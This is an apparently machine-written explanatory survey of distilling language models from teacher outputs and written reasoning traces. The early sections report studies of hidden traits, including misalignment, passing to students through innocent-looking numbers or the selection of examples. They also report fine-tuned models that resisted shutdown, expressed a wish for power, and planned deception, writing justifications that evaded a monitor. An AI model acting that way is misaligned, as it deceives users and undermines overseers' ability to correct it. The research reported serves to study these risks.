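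Cloud and colleagues threw out any of the teacher's replies that weren't plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student began as the same model as the teacher but never received the teacher's instruction about owls. When asked for its favorite animal after training, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such students also bring up owls in answers to everyday questions.

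Harmful traits also passed on. One teacher had become malicious in many situations after training on insecure code. Its student picked up some of this behavior from lists of numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The student usually didn't acquire the teacher's trait when the two came from different base models. This suggests the numbers don't contain a coded message about owls that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting model matters.

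Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters. The teacher takes one small gradient step, Δ<sub>T</sub>, that makes it more likely to name owls. The student then takes one small gradient step, Δ<sub>S</sub>, towards matching the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, such as the number prompts. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's step changed its outputs by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, and if the student minimizes the squared difference, with a step size η, its own step is

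$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. The teacher moved in the direction that most reduced its loss on naming owls, so for small enough steps the student's loss on naming owls also falls, unless the dot product of the two steps is exactly zero. This holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to owls.

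A toy model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, shows how this happens. Its output on number prompts is *u* + *v*, and its tendency to name owls is *u*. Raising the teacher's *u* by 0.1 makes it name owls more often and also raises its number output by 0.1. The student is trained only on the higher number output, and gradient descent raises its *u* and *v* by 0.05 each. The student now matches the teacher's numbers, and its tendency to name owls has risen by half as much as the teacher's. In a different model, raising *u* might make owls less likely, and training on the same numbers would then make the student name owls less often.

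The theorem covers one very small step, while real fine-tuning takes many larger ones. It also gives only the direction of the change, which could be too small to notice. Still, it is relevant to the problem of underdetermined policies, because many students would fit the same numbers and the starting parameters help determine which one training produces. A student that starts from the teacher's parameters tends to move towards the teacher in ways the data don't show.

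In practice the effect is inconsistent. *Subliminal Steering* reports that a teacher with a biased system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Transfer also failed for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans, so the researchers developed a stronger way to bias the teacher.

A student doesn't always need to share the teacher's starting model to pick up its traits, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects. It also describes logit-linear selection, in which a teacher with a biased prompt scores examples in an existing dataset instead of writing new ones, and the student trains on the examples that agree best with the teacher. The choice of examples can therefore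 pass on a bias even if each example looks innocent.

### Copying a skill without the goals

A developer who suspects that a very capable model has bad goals might train a new student on its answers to ordinary questions, hoping to pass on the skill without the goals. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They started with models that had been trained to suppress certain abilities but could quickly regain them, then trained students with random starting parameters on those models' outputs. The students learned the visible behavior but little of the hidden ability.

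But a hidden ability that a teacher doesn't use is different from a goal that affects what it writes. If the teacher's goals shape even a few of its answers, the student can learn them from those answers. If the two models share a starting point, the student might also acquire the goals from answers that look harmless. This matters because developers often distill between models of the same family. A student from another family should be safer, but Draganov and colleagues' results mean this isn't guaranteed.

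Training on answers can also change how a student reasons. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that normally reason before they reply, switched the reasoning off, and fine-tuned them on harmful behavior in narrow areas, such as bad medical advice. When the reasoning was switched back on, the harmful behavior persisted and spread to unrelated questions, where the models gave false answers, expressed a wish for power and resisted shutdown. Some reasoning traces contained open plans to deceive the user. Others contained harmless-sounding justifications, for instance that it was safe to take several sleeping pills at once, and a monitor reading the traces often missed these.

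The training examples contained no reasoning, so the models weren't copying those justifications from the data. Training had changed how the models behaved, and when they could reason again, they produced reasons that fit their new behavior. A developer therefore can't assume that leaving out the teacher's reasoning will leave the student's reasoning unaffected.

Students trained without the reasoning also learn much less of the teacher's skill, at least in subjects like math. Conduct seems to transfer more easily. The students that learned none of ChatGPT's factual accuracy from its conversations still became less toxic, because they copied its habit of declining certain requests. That was useful to their developers, but anyone who wants a teacher's skill without its goals needs skill to transfer more easily than conduct.

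## How written reasons are used as training data

To pass on more of a teacher's skill than its answers contain, developers usually train the student on the teacher's written reasons too, which is called rationale distillation. The methods differ mainly in where the reasons go in a training example and whether the student still has to write reasons after deployment.

### Reasons before the answer

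The simplest method dates from late 2022. For each question in a training set, the teacher writes its reasons and then an answer. The student trains to write both, in that order, with the ordinary SFT loss. At test time, the student writes reasons for a new question before answering, so its answer can build on them.

In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on solutions that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM wrote for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They showed PaLM the right answer before it wrote its reasons, which raised the share of solutions with correct final answers from 60% to 79%, and they discarded the solutions with wrong answers. A student trained only on answers solved 8.1% of the test problems, while one trained on reasons and answers solved 22.0%. The second student's score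 rose to 38.2% when a program corrected the arithmetic in its equations, so it had often set up a problem correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

Magister and colleagues also tested whether a student could extend a procedure to longer problems. One task was tracking a coin as people flip it, a small version of parity. After training on sequences of two, the answers-only student scored 13.1% on sequences of three, far worse than guessing, while the student trained on reasons scored 86.7%. But on sequences of four, the answers-only student scored 73.8% and the student trained on reasons scored 70.5%. In another task, joining the last letters of several words, both students scored zero on anything longer than the training examples. So a student can learn to write out the steps of a procedure and still fail to apply it to a slightly longer case.

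Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, got reasons from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. They kept only the solutions with the right final answer. In some runs the teacher wrote many different solutions to each question, 64 for the arithmetic tests below and 8 for the others. The table shows the accuracy of a 6.7-billion-parameter student.

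| Test | Answers only | One solution per question | Many solutions per question | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 15.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 78.9% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 20.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% | 64.7% |
| Date Understanding | 14.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% | 73.9% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 65.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| CommonSenseQA | 76.2% | 56.8% | not tested | 61.8% |

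The answers-only student could beat the teacher on the two common-sense tests because the answers it was trained on came from the datasets, not from the teacher. Adding reasons to the training data made the student worse on both tests.

Extra solutions from the teacher helped on every test where Ho and colleagues tried them. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) points out that large models spread their probability over many chains of reasoning. One solution is a single sample from these chains, so a student that sees several learns more about what the teacher might do. Some of the gains may come from familiar wording, since many training and test questions shared a template, but the students kept meaningful ability on new templates.

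These scores are now history. They come from models that could barely do arithmetic, but the training format is still in use.

### Reasons as a second task

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, separated the reasons from the answer. Each question appears twice in the training data, once with a prefix that asks for the answer (the "label") and once with a prefix that asks for the reasons. Here is the ticket problem in both formats:

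| Method | Input | Text the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the answer | A ticket costs 12 euros and children pay half. How much do two adults and three children pay in total? | Two adults pay 24. A child pays 6, so three children pay 18. Together that is 42. --> 42 |
| Reasons as a second task, first example | [label] A ticket costs 12 euros and children pay half. How much do two adults and three children pay in total? | 42 |
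| Reasons as a second task, second example | [rationale] A ticket costs 12 euros and children pay half. How much do two adults and three children pay in total? | Two adults pay 24. A child pays 6, so three children pay 18. Together that is 42. |

The arrow is the separator that Ho and colleagues used. In the second method, the loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

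Both terms are cross-entropy losses, and λ sets how much the reasons count. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training on answers.

At test time the developer uses only the label prefix, and the student replies "42" at once, so it takes no more compute to run than a student trained only on answers. The reasons can affect its answer only because both tasks train the same parameters, as in Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out experiment. One drawback is that the student can't work through a long problem before it replies. Another is that if someone asks it for a rationale, the text it writes isn't the working that led to its answer.

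Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on small T5 students, again with PaLM as the teacher. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained with reasons needed only 12.5% of the examples to beat a student trained on the full dataset with answers alone. It needed 25% on ANLI, a harder dataset of the same kind, 75% on CommonSenseQA, and 80% on SVAMP. One example with reasons was therefore worth roughly eight bare answers on e-SNLI and four on ANLI, but only about 1.3 on the other two. Altabaa and colleagues' theory describes this ratio, which again depends heavily on the task.

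With all the data, the method raised accuracy from 43.6% to 49.6% on ANLI and by one to three points on the other datasets. Putting the reasons before the answer gave 43.5% on ANLI, slightly worse than using no reasons.

### Language-understanding tasks

Training on written reasons can hurt performance on tasks that don't require many steps. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as classifying topics and detecting a writer's stance. A commercial model that had seen the correct labels wrote about 250,000 rationales for these datasets. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 students in five ways. The table gives the students' average accuracy over five tasks.

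| Training method | 0.5B student | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Reasons, then label | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Label, then reasons | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Two separate tasks, one pooled loss | 70.5% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Two separate tasks, two separate losses | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Only the last method consistently beat labels alone. It is close to Hsieh and colleagues' method with equal weights on the two losses.

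Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the loss is averaged. Suppose the reasons take 29 tokens and the label takes one. If the loss is averaged over all 30 tokens, the label gets a thirtieth of the weight, and the student can reach a low loss by writing fluent reasons while often getting the label wrong. Averaging the reason loss and the label loss separately and then adding them gives the label half the weight. In their tests of different weights, an equal split worked best.

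The students also did worse when they reasoned at test time. The 7B student in the last row fell from 88.8% to 81.8%. Annotators reviewed 400 cases from two tasks in which this student was right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, and few were errors in logic. A direct answer may depend on one key phrase, but written reasoning tends to go through the whole passage, which gives a small model more chances to misread something.

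The benefit of the last method was larger on unfamiliar tasks. When Shi and colleagues trained on every task except the one they tested, adding reasons raised the 0.5B student's score from 28.2% to 39.4% in reading comprehension and from 26.9% to 41.1% in linguistics. The 7B student gained between 0.5 and 2.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that reasons can teach a small student something it can use on new kinds of tasks, even where they add little on familiar ones.

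### Explanatory replies and long reasoning traces

Other developers trained students on long, explanatory replies. The best-known example is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers described in 2023. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions from existing collections, along with a system prompt asking for an explanation, such as an instruction to think step by step and justify the answer. Orca received the system prompt and question as input and was trained on the whole reply with the SFT loss. The reasons could appear anywhere in the reply, and at test time Orca also explained its answers in this way.

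Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But Orca trained on millions of replies and Vicuna on tens of thousands of conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The company then made about 800,000 training examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces and the rest covering tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The math examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the code examples about 7,400.

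DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on these examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students included four Qwen models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. DeepSeek used the 2022 method, which puts the reasons before the answer and applies a cross-entropy loss to both. The traces changed in length and quality, and now include checks, doubts and abandoned attempts. Traces from a much stronger model can be too hard for a small student to imitate.

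DeepSeek partly designed the style of these traces. R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, learned from rewards alone and wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Human annotators rewrote some of its traces in a conversational first-person style, and a language model rewrote more in the same way. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on the rewritten traces, then started R1's reinforcement learning from that model. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". A student model that writes "wait, let me check" may therefore be copying a style that DeepSeek chose to suit readers.

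Fine-tuning on filtered long traces is now the usual way to make a small reasoning model, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) still describe it as standard in *HEAL*. Developers also use it between rounds of reinforcement learning. They collect traces from the improved model, fine-tune the original model on them, and begin the next round from the fine-tuned model. Luo and colleagues describe more recent work that extends distillation from single replies to whole runs of an agent.

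### Rejection sampling

The usual filter for traces is rejection sampling. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the student trains only on the solutions whose answers match. DeepSeek used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge answers that a simple rule couldn't check. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

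The filter changes what the student learns. If *y*★ is the right answer to case *x*, the kept reasons have the distribution

$$p_{\text{kept}}(r \mid x) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\; p(y^\star \mid r, x)}{p(y^\star \mid x)}$$

The more often a line of reasoning ends in the right answer, the more common it becomes in the training data. The student therefore imitates the teacher's successful attempts, which may help explain how Ho and colleagues' student beat its teacher on Date Understanding.

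But the formula has no term for whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose a teacher properly solves 60% of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. A fifth of its guesses are right, so 68% of its solutions pass the filter, and about one in eight of those contains unsound reasoning. The real figure can be higher. On Date Understanding, Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the teacher's solutions that reached the correct answer.

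Rejection sampling also can't check whether the stated reasons determined the answer. An adviser who bases a recommendation on the person's distress but justifies it by discussing the business plan would pass the filter whenever the advice was right. Many requests, including most requests for personal advice, also have no known answer to compare with.

The filter also removes the hardest problems, because the teacher rarely or never solves them. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt problems from the 2025 AIME competition 64 times each, and it never reached the right answer on about 13% of the hard ones. A student trained on the remaining solutions therefore gets mostly easy and medium problems. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the others by giving the teacher hints based on the known answer, much as Magister and colleagues did. This produces post-hoc rationales, which are reasons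 written to justify an answer the model already had.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A developer could train a small model directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. DeepSeek tried both this method and distillation on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the distilled version did better on every benchmark in the comparison.

A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail in the same way, they score the same, and the model learns nothing from that question. A student that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. But a teacher's trace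 immediately gives the student a correct solution to learn from, with a loss on every token.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this account. It counts how many problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, which roughly measures what the model can do at all. A 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 continued to solve considerably more problems than its base model as *k* increased, so it was solving problems that the base model could not. Reinforcement learning on the same base model mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

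On the 2024 AIME, the base model got 10.3% of its attempts right and solved 43.3% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. After distillation, the same student got 52.4% of its attempts right and solved 83.3% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts.

Distillation isn't always the better method. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without a teacher's traces, though it started from a 671-billion-parameter model that could already solve some of the problems. Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning to bring a small model closer to the level of an existing larger model.

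### Teachers trained to explain

A model trained to solve problems isn't necessarily good at explaining them. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, therefore trained a teacher for the purpose at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher receives a question *q* together with its full solution *s*, and writes an explanation *e* that connects them. Its reward, slightly simplified, is

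$$r = \log p_{\text{student}}(s \mid q, e) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid q, s)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(e \mid q)\big)$$

The first term is high when a student model assigns the solution a high probability after reading the explanation. On its own, it would reward an explanation that just states the answer. The second term prevents this by comparing the teacher's next-token probabilities with those of a student given only the question and the explanation so far. In the ticket problem, "The total is 42" makes the answer very likely, but the student would assign it a low probability as an opening sentence because no working comes before it. "Two adults pay 24" would be a more probable opening. Both terms are averages over tokens, so one unexplained leap in a long explanation might have little effect on them. Cetin and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the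 single worst token.

After this training, the teacher writes explanations for a set of problems, and the final student learns, with the usual SFT loss, to write an explanation and then the solution. At test time, the student does not see a solution.

Cetin and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter teacher with R1, using the same 17,000 problems. Students with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.5% on three math and science tests after training on the smaller teacher's explanations, and 46.6% after training on R1's edited traces. Without this training, they averaged 39.2%. Students with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.2% and 71.5%, respectively. Sakana AI's announcement lists 26.3% and 18.9% for the smaller students, but these seem to be relative improvements over the untrained student, not test scores.

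The differences between the two methods are small. The smaller student's gain on AIME, from 20.0% to 23.3%, is one extra problem out of 30. It is more impressive that such a small teacher could match R1, since the same model solved only 10% of the AIME problems before it was trained as a teacher.

The solutions come from the dataset, and the teacher supplies a route to them that a student can follow. Because the teacher never has to solve the problems, the student doesn't learn how the teacher would solve them. That may be what a developer wants for mathematics, where any valid route will do, but it would be less useful for passing on an expert's judgement about which of several routes to take.

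### The choices behind a trace

A trace shows the steps the teacher took, but not the alternatives it might have taken at each one. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLKD* that this is a basic weakness of SFT on traces. In their view, each reasoning step involves choosing the next sub-problem and then solving it. SFT treats the trace as one long string of tokens, so the student memorizes the steps without learning how to choose them.

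One method rewards the student for making the same choices as the teacher. A separate model splits each reasoning trace into steps, each with a plan, a sub-question and an answer. A program then compares the student's steps with the teacher's in order. Each matching plan earns one point, which is halved if the sub-question differs and halved again if the answer differs. Scoring stops at the first plan that doesn't match. The student trains by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of this score and a reward for the correct final answer.

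In the ticket problem, suppose the teacher works out the adults' price, then the children's, then adds them. A student that follows the same plan but forgets the discount gets one point for the first step and half a point for each of the other two, or 2 out of 3. A student that starts with the children and correctly reaches 42 could get no points for its steps, because its first plan doesn't match. The student is therefore still judged against a single written path, which is the fault Xu and colleagues find in SFT. SFT can also teach more than one path if the training data contain several solutions to each problem, as Ho and colleagues' did.

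There is some evidence for the objection. When Xu and colleagues had R1 and its distilled student solve the same problems 16 times each, R1's steps varied more between attempts. Training with the new reward moved the student's variety closer to R1's, but the gain in accuracy was small. The student's average rose from 52.4% to 53.6% over 64 attempts at each AIME problem, and from 50.2% to 52.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

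The method helped more when the model hadn't been trained on R1's traces. It raised the base model's AIME average from 10.3% to 21.0% with only 3,200 problems. Plain SFT on 800,000 examples reached 52.4%, so a model can learn a lot by copying traces when it has enough of them.

Xu and colleagues also compared the two methods on equal data, 3,200 training problems chosen to be unlike the test problems. The student's scores rose during training with the new reward and fell during SFT. This fits their claim that SFT encourages memorization. However, the two students also learned from different text, since the SFT student copied R1's text while the other learned from its own attempts.

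## Whether the reasoning must be correct, relevant or genuine

To test whether a student trained on written reasons learns from what they say, researchers have shuffled the reasons, put errors in them or replaced them with reasons from a different problem, then measured how much the student still learned. Others kept the reasons correct and changed how the teacher came to write them. The results depend a lot on whether the student has to use its own reasons to reach the answer.

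### Shuffled reasons

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small students on multiple-choice commonsense questions. They gave the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the correct answer to each question, and it wrote a short rationale for that answer. Some students trained on the rationale followed by the answer, and others on the reverse order. In some runs, they also shuffled the words within each rationale. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest student, GPT-2.

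| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 71.3% | 74.9% | 71.3% |

Shuffling the rationale made almost no difference when it came after the answer, because the student had already answered and never relied on the scrambled text. When the scrambled rationale came first, accuracy fell sharply, to 32.9% on QuaRel. QuaRel questions have two options, so this is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and the student probably often failed to give a usable answer.

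The last row uses only the 15 tokens of each rationale that contributed most to the answer, as measured by a standard method. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". The 15 tokens worked at least as well as the full rationale, which averaged 36 tokens. Words picked by human annotators also helped, though less. Words chosen with word2vec, an older method for comparing the meanings of words, gave almost no benefit, so the choice of words matters.

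Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the student simply benefits from extra computation by putting meaningless tokens before the answer. This raised accuracy, sometimes substantially, but the gains leveled off at about 11 tokens and never matched those from a real rationale. The most likely explanation, which also fits Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out experiment, is that learning to predict the relevant words changes how the student represents the question, which can happen even if the words don't form an argument.

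### Errors in long traces

Long math traces are a harder test, because the student has to work out the answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with 4,618 traces in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview reached the right answer. They damaged these traces in several ways and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. They also trained a student on an equal number of traces that reached a wrong answer.

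| Training traces | Average of four math tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Wrong final answer | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
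| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% | 13.3% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | 10.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a student learns from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps has little effect. After training on traces with shuffled steps, the student began more than 92% of its replies with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although it had no earlier reasoning to reconsider.

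The conclusion is too strong, though. Replacing every digit ruined the student's performance, and using steps from other problems changes a trace's content as well as its structure. The student may also tolerate 70% random digits because the noise averages out over many examples, not because content is unimportant. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7% of the time, so a student that writes the most probable digit will usually write the right one. When every digit is random, the right one is no more likely than any other.

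A trace with a wrong final answer can also be mostly sound. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers. The difference is two problems, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. But most of the traces the filter removed were long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, which may be the most useful kind for training a student.

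Wrong traces from a model can even be better training data than correct solutions from people. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found this for traces from a more capable model, usually of the student's own family. It suggests that such traces are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the student would write itself. Correct traces also vary in value. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) tests whether cutting the text that continues after a trace has reached its conclusion produces a better student.

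### Wrong facts and irrelevant traces

Researchers can't easily check every step of a long trace written in ordinary language. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, therefore used a program to write short traces with two checkable parts, the type of question and the facts needed to answer it. One question asked where a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. The correct trace listed the question type as overlapping periods and included the line about his job at a museum. The incorrect trace listed a different question type and included a line about an irrelevant job. The final answer in the training data was always correct.

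| Test and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (dates), Qwen 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches), Qwen 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short stories), Qwen 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

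Training on correct traces worked better than training on wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons, and training on answers alone worked better than training on correct traces in five. According to the abstract, correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, but the rate varies widely between datasets. On bAbI, students trained on correct traces answered 94% of the questions correctly but found the right supporting facts for only 25%, so most of their right answers followed a flawed trace.

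These questions take only a step or two, so a student can answer them without using the trace. If every training example pairs a wrong trace with a right answer, training tends to teach the student to ignore the trace. Bhambri and colleagues similarly suggest that the student learns the form of the trace and ignores its meaning.

Traces help a lot on mazes, which is harder to explain this way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces recorded every step of A*, a standard search algorithm. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, and one trained on traces and paths solved 79.9%. The researchers then paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. The model trained on these irrelevant traces solved 83.3%.

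On another type of maze, with loops and open areas, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% and the one trained on correct traces solved 56.2%. Training on a mix of swapped and correct traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone, though accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. A model that sees a mixture can't rely on the traces or safely ignore them. Valmeekam and colleagues think it matters more that traces are consistent than that they are correct.

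But models trained on irrelevant traces fail on most problems with many dependent steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems. A program records which quantities each answer depends on, so it can check every step. Models trained on swapped traces still solved 82% of problems like those in training. They solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen, where a model trained on correct traces solved 98.8%. On problems longer than any in training, they scored 16% to 17%, about the score from always answering zero, while the model trained on correct traces scored between 58% and 83%.

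Milder damage had little effect here too. Shuffling the training traces at a 10% rate gave 60.1% accuracy on the longest problems, compared with 58.0% for clean traces, although none of the resulting traces passed the program's checks. At a 30% rate, accuracy fell to 27.8%.

The collapse on longer problems may occur because a model can do only a limited amount of work before it writes each token. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying the state of a calculation from one step to the next. On this view, a model needs little written working for a short problem, so an irrelevant trace does no harm. For a long problem it needs written intermediate results, which a trace about another problem doesn't contain. It is less clear why the maze models could do without a relevant trace. The maze, question-answering and word-problem experiments share an author, Subbarao Kambhampati,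 so they aren't fully independent evidence.

### Reasons written to reach a known answer

A trace can be correct and relevant, and still be poor training data because of how the teacher wrote it. Developers often show the teacher the right answer when it can't solve a problem, as Magister and colleagues did with PaLM. An influential version of this method comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. In STaR a model is its own teacher:

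1. The model writes reasons and an answer for every training question.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes new reasons that lead to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
3. A program keeps the reasons that end in the right answer and removes the hint from the examples.
4. The original model trains on these examples, and the improved model begins the next round.

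Without rationalization, the model would learn nothing from the questions it gets wrong. Adding it raised a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On the math problems in GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and rationalization supplied examples for 0.5% of the training problems.

Rationalization, in which the model reads the answer in its prompt, usually produces different reasoning from rejection sampling, because text written to justify a known answer usually differs from text written to find it. Rejection sampling keeps the reasons the model would write on its own, given that they end in the right answer. If the model wrote reasons from that same distribution after seeing the answer, showing it the answer would just be a quicker way to get the same data. In the ticket problem, however, a model that has seen the answer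 might write: "The total should be 42. Two adults pay 24, which leaves 18 for three children. That is 6 each, or half price, so 42 is right." Every step is true, and the example passes the filter, but a student can't start a new problem this way because it doesn't know the total yet.

### The one-bit experiment

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference harms performance in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They call their test the one-bit experiment because it changes only one thing. Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of traces for the same math problems. It saw only the problem for one set, while for the other it also saw the right answer and was asked to write reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and only problems with a correct trace in both sets, which left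 935. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, using the same settings.

The table gives the students' scores, averaged over three training runs. For the two code tests, the researchers repeated the experiment with programming problems, using a reference solution as the "answer" and a filter that ran each program.

| Test | Answer hidden from the teacher | Answer shown to the teacher |
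|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition math) | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| Minerva (graduate science and math) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 72.8% | 63.6% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, general knowledge) | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice, science) | 37.6% | 40.2% |

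The loss tended to increase with problem difficulty, from none on the easiest level of MATH-500 to about 20 points on the two hardest levels. Neither student had access to any answers at test time.

The original Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on traces generated with the answer hidden did not measurably improve it. The main experiment therefore shows more about how traces generated with the answer shown damage a good model than about how they affect what a student learns. A weaker model with more room to improve rose from 79.6% to 89.7% with the answer hidden, but only to 82.4% with it shown.

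#### Answer-first traces

Lee and colleagues measured how often the correct answer appeared in the first 20% of a trace. This answer-first rate was 26.6% when the teacher wasn't given the answer and 47.4% when it was. The students learned this pattern from the traces. On MATH-500, the student trained on traces from the teacher that was given the answer stated its own final answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student.

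Lee and colleagues then kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the teacher to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student's MATH-500 score rose from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%, about a point below the score of the student whose teacher was not given the answer. So most of the harm came from asking the teacher to argue towards the answer rather than from giving it the answer.

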